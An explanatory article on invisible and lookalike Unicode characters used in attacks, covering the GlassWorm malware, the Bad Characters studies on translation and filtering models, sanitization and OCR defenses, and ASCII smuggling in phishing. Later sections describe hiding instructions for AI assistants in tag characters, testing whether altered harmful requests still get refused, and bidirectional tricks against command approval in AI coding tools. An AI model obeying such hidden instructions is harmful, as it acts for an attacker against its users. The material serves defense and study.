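GlassWorm hid its code in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set which of two forms the preceding character takes, such as the plain or colorful version of a symbol. A long run of them can store data. One string that Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* examined contained 6,492 invisible characters and looked like an empty pair of quotation marks.

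Unlike Trojan Source, which makes reviewers read visible characters in a different order from the one the machine runs, GlassWorm does not change the order of characters. Ullrich (2025) explains in *Unicode* that it used variation selectors only to encode pieces of code. A JavaScript interpreter treats the selectors as the contents of a string and does nothing with them until other code, written in normal characters, decodes the string and runs the result.

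Koi told developers that a reviewer would see only blank space. Nitai Sasson questioned this on the Unicode Consortium's mailing list in March 2026, after looking at Koi's screenshot, which shows an apparently empty string being passed to a decoding function. Sasson thought that line was plainly suspicious and regarded the technique as a new way of disguising a string. Sasson is right that the attack leaves something to find, and a scanner could catch it by looking for text being decoded and executed, without any Unicode-specific checks. But a reviewer has to notice one odd line in a large and otherwise sensible change, and because the string is hidden, they don't see the most obvious warning sign, a long block of gibberish.

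### Whether editors would have shown it

Sources disagree about whether Visual Studio Code reveals these characters. Endor Labs compared the payload file in Visual Studio Code and in a hex editor, which shows raw bytes, and reported that the payload was invisible in Visual Studio Code. But the editor's developers say it highlights uncommon invisible characters in source code by default, and GitHub repeated in 2025 that it highlights hidden text.

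The wording of the release notes covers variation selectors, though it does not name them. The payload was in a JavaScript file, so the exception for Markdown does not apply. Neither does the February 2022 exemption, which requires visible letters from another script. An unmodified copy of Visual Studio Code should therefore highlight the string. The screenshot from Endor Labs is weak evidence against this because it comes without the editor's settings. The highlight would not have helped most victims anyway, because Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically and few people read the source of an extension they already use.

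Iñiguez Goia (2026), in *vim does not display unicode variation selectors*, reported in January that Vim showed nothing where a GlassWorm-style string should be, and that none of its display options helped. This reverses the 2021 result for Vim. Vim's code treats variation selectors as marks that combine with the preceding character and take up no space, so it never prints their code points in angle brackets the way it does for some other invisible characters.

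Vim's maintainer, Christian Brabandt, asked whether these characters weren't meant to be invisible. Another participant, Peter Kenny, asked where such a change would stop, since Unicode has many kinds of blank space, and suggested an optional plugin. The project closed the report. In March, Rezende (2026) raised the problem again in *Add mitigations for attacks that use unicode steganography*, this time asking for a warning whenever such characters enter a file. The developers were still discussing it in early April, when one proposed an option to print the code points.

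An editor could address Kenny's worry about legitimate uses by exposing long runs of variation selectors and leaving emoji alone. An emoji needs only one variation selector after a visible character, while GlassWorm strings thousands together. On the Unicode mailing list, Peter (2026) pointed out that such runs do not conform to the standard, but that Technical Standard 55 gives no specific guidance on how to display them. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed writing the prohibition into Unicode 18.0.

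Reordering does not appear to have featured in any comparable campaign. Attackers may yet use it against AI coding tools that ask a person's permission before running a command. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, that bidirectional controls could lead someone to approve a different command from the one on the screen.

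## Cleaning text before a language system reads it

Banners and highlighting help only when a person is looking at a screen. Translation systems, spam filters and chatbots process the stored characters directly, often with nobody checking, so their developers have to remove, replace or reject suspicious characters before the text reaches the model. This is called input sanitization. It is fairly easy for a spam filter that handles only English, but much harder for a system that must also handle Persian, Russian and emoji.

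### What a few hidden characters did in 2021

For *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues attacked eight models from Facebook, IBM, Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft, including three closed commercial services. Between them, the models translated text, detected abusive comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, found names, and recognized emotions.

The researchers could send a model any text but could not see how it worked internally. For each sentence, their program usually started with 32 random ways to place the hidden changes, then mixed and varied them for up to ten rounds, keeping whichever did the most damage. They allowed at most five changes per sentence, each of which was an invisible character, a homoglyph, a reordered pair of characters, or an extra letter followed by a backspace.

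The clearest example in "Bad Characters" is the sentence "And I think about my father", which Facebook's model translated into French. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Invisible characters added | BLEU score | What the French output means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the road for my father. |
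| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And", dozens of times over, then a few fragments |

In the version with one invisible character, the character came after the "a" in "about", leaving "bout", a French word for "end". In the version with two, one split "father" after "fat". The model apparently processed the fragments as words. This is only one sentence, but in the larger tests more changes also worsened the results for nearly every combination of model and technique.

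An attacker could also often choose which wrong answer a model gave. With five changes, the researchers got the label they wanted from the sentence-comparison model in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about 33% with no changes. Sentences altered to fool Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa, though the researchers tried only 20 sentences on each.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's abuse detector or on the models for names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues think these models' tokenizers, which split text into pieces, probably ignored the characters. If so, the tokenizers unintentionally sanitized the input, and this protected the models from invisible characters. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletions still worsened the same models' results.

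Boucher later extended the tests to search engines, using an altered copy of Simple English Wikipedia. On Google, zero-width spaces hid all the pages from ordinary searches, while two similar characters, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, hid almost none. Google was evidently ignoring some invisible characters but not others. On Bing, all three hid 98% of the pages.

A fraudster could use this gap to promote a useless drug by putting the same hidden character into the drug's name on fake websites and in a social media post. Anyone who copies the name from the post into a search engine gets the fake sites first, because no other pages contain that exact string. A search engine can prevent this by cleaning its index and its users' queries in the same way.

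Boucher reported only one repair after the disclosure, Google's partial fix to Translate. It covered homoglyphs and invisible characters, but bidirectional control characters could still cause mistranslations.

### A different repair for each trick

Boucher and colleagues advise removing a standard set of invisible characters before the text reaches the model. Where an application needs these characters, they suggest adding them to the model's vocabulary so that it does not treat them as unknown symbols. In his thesis, Boucher is more doubtful about relying on the tokenizer, because a model that recognizes an invisible character still receives text unlike most of its training data, and recognizing a bidirectional control does not put the surrounding characters in the right order.

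Deletion characters are simpler to handle. Few applications have a legitimate use for them, so the software can carry out the deletion itself or raise a warning.

Software can repair reordered text in two ways. If users can see their input, the software can display it without the controls, so that a user who pastes the altered bank instruction sees account 4321 and notices the mistake. Otherwise, the software can run the Bidirectional Algorithm and store the characters in the order a reader would see them. This works for English but would store ordinary Hebrew words backwards, so a multilingual system has to limit it to text that a control has forced out of its natural direction.

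Homoglyphs, or characters that look alike, are the hardest to clean. A developer can write a table that converts each unusual lookalike to its common counterpart, but Unicode already had more than 143,000 characters in 2021. Converting every Cyrillic а to a Latin a would also corrupt ordinary Russian. Boucher therefore suggests checking one word at a time. People often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, so this check can catch a "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter without flagging a Russian word in an English sentence. The system can then stop and raise an alarm, or convert the odd letter to the word's main alphabet. It should not discard the word, because attackers could then delete any word they liked by changing one of its letters.

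The check cannot catch a capital I in place of a lowercase l, since both are Latin. It also misses words made entirely of lookalikes, such as the Russian сор ("litter"), which looks the same as the English "cop" in most fonts.

### One string through the cleaner

Suppose a payment system receives a message that appears on screen as "Ｐay paypal 1234". The capital P is a full-width letter, a wide form designed to sit beside Chinese and Japanese characters. The first a in "paypal" is Cyrillic, a zero-width space follows the y, and a right-to-left override reverses the digits. The table uses code points in angle brackets for characters that a reader would miss.

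| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Original | `Ｐay p<U+0430>y<U+200B>pal <U+202E>4321` |
| Normalize with NFKC | `Pay p<U+0430>y<U+200B>pal <U+202E>4321` |
| Remove the zero-width space | `Pay p<U+0430>ypal <U+202E>4321` |
| Replace the odd letter in a mixed word | `Pay paypal <U+202E>4321` |
| Put the digits in displayed order | `Pay paypal 1234` |

NFKC is a common form of normalization, the standard Unicode procedure for converting equivalent ways of writing a text into one form. It changes the full-width P because Unicode defines that character as a variant of the ordinary P. It leaves the Cyrillic а because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, and it leaves the zero-width space and the override because Unicode defines no equivalents for them. Running only NFKC therefore leaves all three deceptive characters in the text and removes only the full-width P, which a careful reader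 might have noticed.

Invisible characters should be removed before the check for words that mix alphabets. Some software treats a zero-width space as the end of a word, so an attacker could otherwise put one on each side of the Cyrillic letter, and no word would contain both alphabets. But the removal step must not delete the override, because that would leave 4321, the wrong account, and remove the only evidence that the reader saw something else.

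### Invisible characters that people need

Removing every invisible character would damage ordinary text in some languages. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep neighboring letters from connecting. Without it, به‌روز ("up to date") becomes بهروز, the man's name Behruz. But U+200C is also one of the three invisible characters that Boucher and colleagues used in their attacks.

Removing zero-width joiners also splits a family emoji into separate figures. Normalization can change meanings too, since NFKC turns 10² into 102.

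A narrower rule would keep the non-joiner between Arabic-script letters and remove it between Latin ones, where it has almost no use. That would protect English text without harming Persian, although an attacker writing in Persian could still exploit the non-joiner. More simply, a filter can clean a temporary copy as aggressively as needed and leave the original untouched. A translation system can't do this, because its output depends on the text it cleans. The researchers likewise caution on the Bad Characters paper's website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, that a defense suited to an English system may be wrong for a multilingual search engine.

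### Reading the text from a picture

Boucher and colleagues also proposed a general defense that draws the text as an image, reads the image back with optical character recognition (OCR), and gives the result to the model. Two strings that look the same should produce the same input, even if their code points differ. The defense needs no list of characters, and a developer can add it to an existing model without retraining.

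Bad Characters tested a defense that draws the text as an image and reads it back with OCR, using 500 altered sentences for each trick from the translation experiment. The defense stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. OCR was only partly responsible, because a separate step had already carried out the deletions and put reordered text into displayed order before the software drew the image. The defense also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2% because OCR sometimes misreads clean text, a substantial loss for a translation service whose users are mostly honest.

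Two years later, some of the same researchers broke the defense. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added small accents to English letters using combining marks, characters that attach an accent to the preceding letter. The accents are visible, so they also appear in the image. A person ignores them, but OCR may output a different letter. With five marks per sentence, the output of TrOCR, Microsoft's text recognition model, differed from the original text by an average of 12 characters.

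The errors then spread to whatever model came next. Each score below is out of 100, though the measures differ from row to row.

| System | No accents | Five accents |
|---|---|---|
| English to French translation, protected by OCR | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Detection of abusive comments, protected by OCR | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| German to English translation, working directly from images | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering, working directly from code points | 67.6 | 5.0 |

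The researchers surveyed 194 people in the United States to check that the sentences were still readable. When asked to retype accented sentences without the accents, between 93.3% and 97.9% did so correctly. At least 80% also correctly judged whether each of twelve accented comments was abusive. Participants saw no unaccented versions, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the accents caused. The attack's main weakness is that it is no longer invisible. A human moderator would notice a page of stray accents, but no one would see them if the filtering were automatic.

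Boucher and colleagues recommend removing combining marks before drawing the image, and say this fully blocks the attack. Their search pattern covers only the main block of 112 marks, out of the 256 they count in Unicode. That was enough in their experiments because the font they used supported none of the others. The pattern also misses ú when the file stores it as the single character U+00FA instead of a u followed by a combining accent, although the two look identical. An attacker could switch to these ready-made letters, though they offer fewer combinations.

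To close that gap, a developer can split every accented letter into a base letter and a mark, then remove the marks. In Spanish, however, this turns *papá*, "dad", into *papa*, "potato". Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that some systems need accents and suggest training those models on altered examples instead. A model trained this way may learn to read text that has been altered too much for people to read.

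### Models that can read invisible text

In the 2021 experiments, invisible characters disrupted how models processed text. With large language models, they can also carry instructions, which is the danger behind GitHub's hidden-text banner. Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) suit this purpose because they mirror the ASCII letters and symbols. Security researchers call the technique ASCII smuggling. The harm it causes depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

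Microsoft (2026) advises developers to remove or normalize tag characters and other invisible code points before an AI assistant processes an email, and to treat tag characters as a strong warning sign. Deleting tag characters does far less harm than deleting the Persian non-joiner, because their one routine use in email is in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, each a black flag followed by tag characters that spell out the region. A cleaner can make an exception for those three sequences. It also needs to handle characters outside the tag block, such as the variation selectors that GlassWorm used to store code.

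Text cleaning for chatbots also has to cover the older techniques. In 2023 Boucher tested Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and Google's Bard. On a scale of how much an alteration disrupted the results, right-to-left overrides scored 100% with both. Homoglyphs scored 93% with Bing and 100% with Bard, while zero-width characters scored between 18% and 37%. These figures are a reason to test current models, but they don't show how those models would do, because the chatbots Boucher tested are now several generations old.

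Developers can run such tests with ready-made tools. garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, has a BadCharacters test that applies all four tricks to harmful requests and checks whether the model still refuses them. It makes one change per request by default, while the original experiments made up to five. It does not test whether the same model would translate an altered bank instruction correctly. TextAttack, a library for testing language models, follows the original experiments more closely and includes their search for the most damaging changes.

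### Tag characters in phishing email

Microsoft's advice came out of its security team's search for hidden AI instructions in email. The rule the team wrote to find them instead detected attackers using the same characters to disguise words from email filters, according to Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*.

The messages offered business loans and credit lines. Their senders put an invisible tag space, U+E0020, inside words such as "funding", turning it into `fun<U+E0020>ding`. The recipient saw an ordinary word, but a filter searching for "funding" would not find it. A machine-learning filter might also split the word into unfamiliar pieces, much as Facebook's translation model did with "father". NFKC would not have helped, because it leaves tag characters in place.

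The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Hundreds of disposable sender domains with names built from words like "capital" and "boost" accounted for roughly 96% of the matches. They sent almost nothing at weekends.

Most of the email went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that, in its tests, its moderation system gave messages the same verdict with or without the hidden characters. If that was already true in February, the campaign got past moderation for some other reason.

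The tag characters also seem to have achieved little against Microsoft's filters. More than 99% of the messages triggered other protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation, the links and the sending address. Microsoft's filters can also read a picture of the message with OCR, as Boucher and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The 99% figure is Microsoft's assessment of its own product, and a simpler filter that relies on matching words could do much worse. The senders largely stopped using the tag characters after 15 May but continued the phishing campaign, which had begun months before they adopted them.
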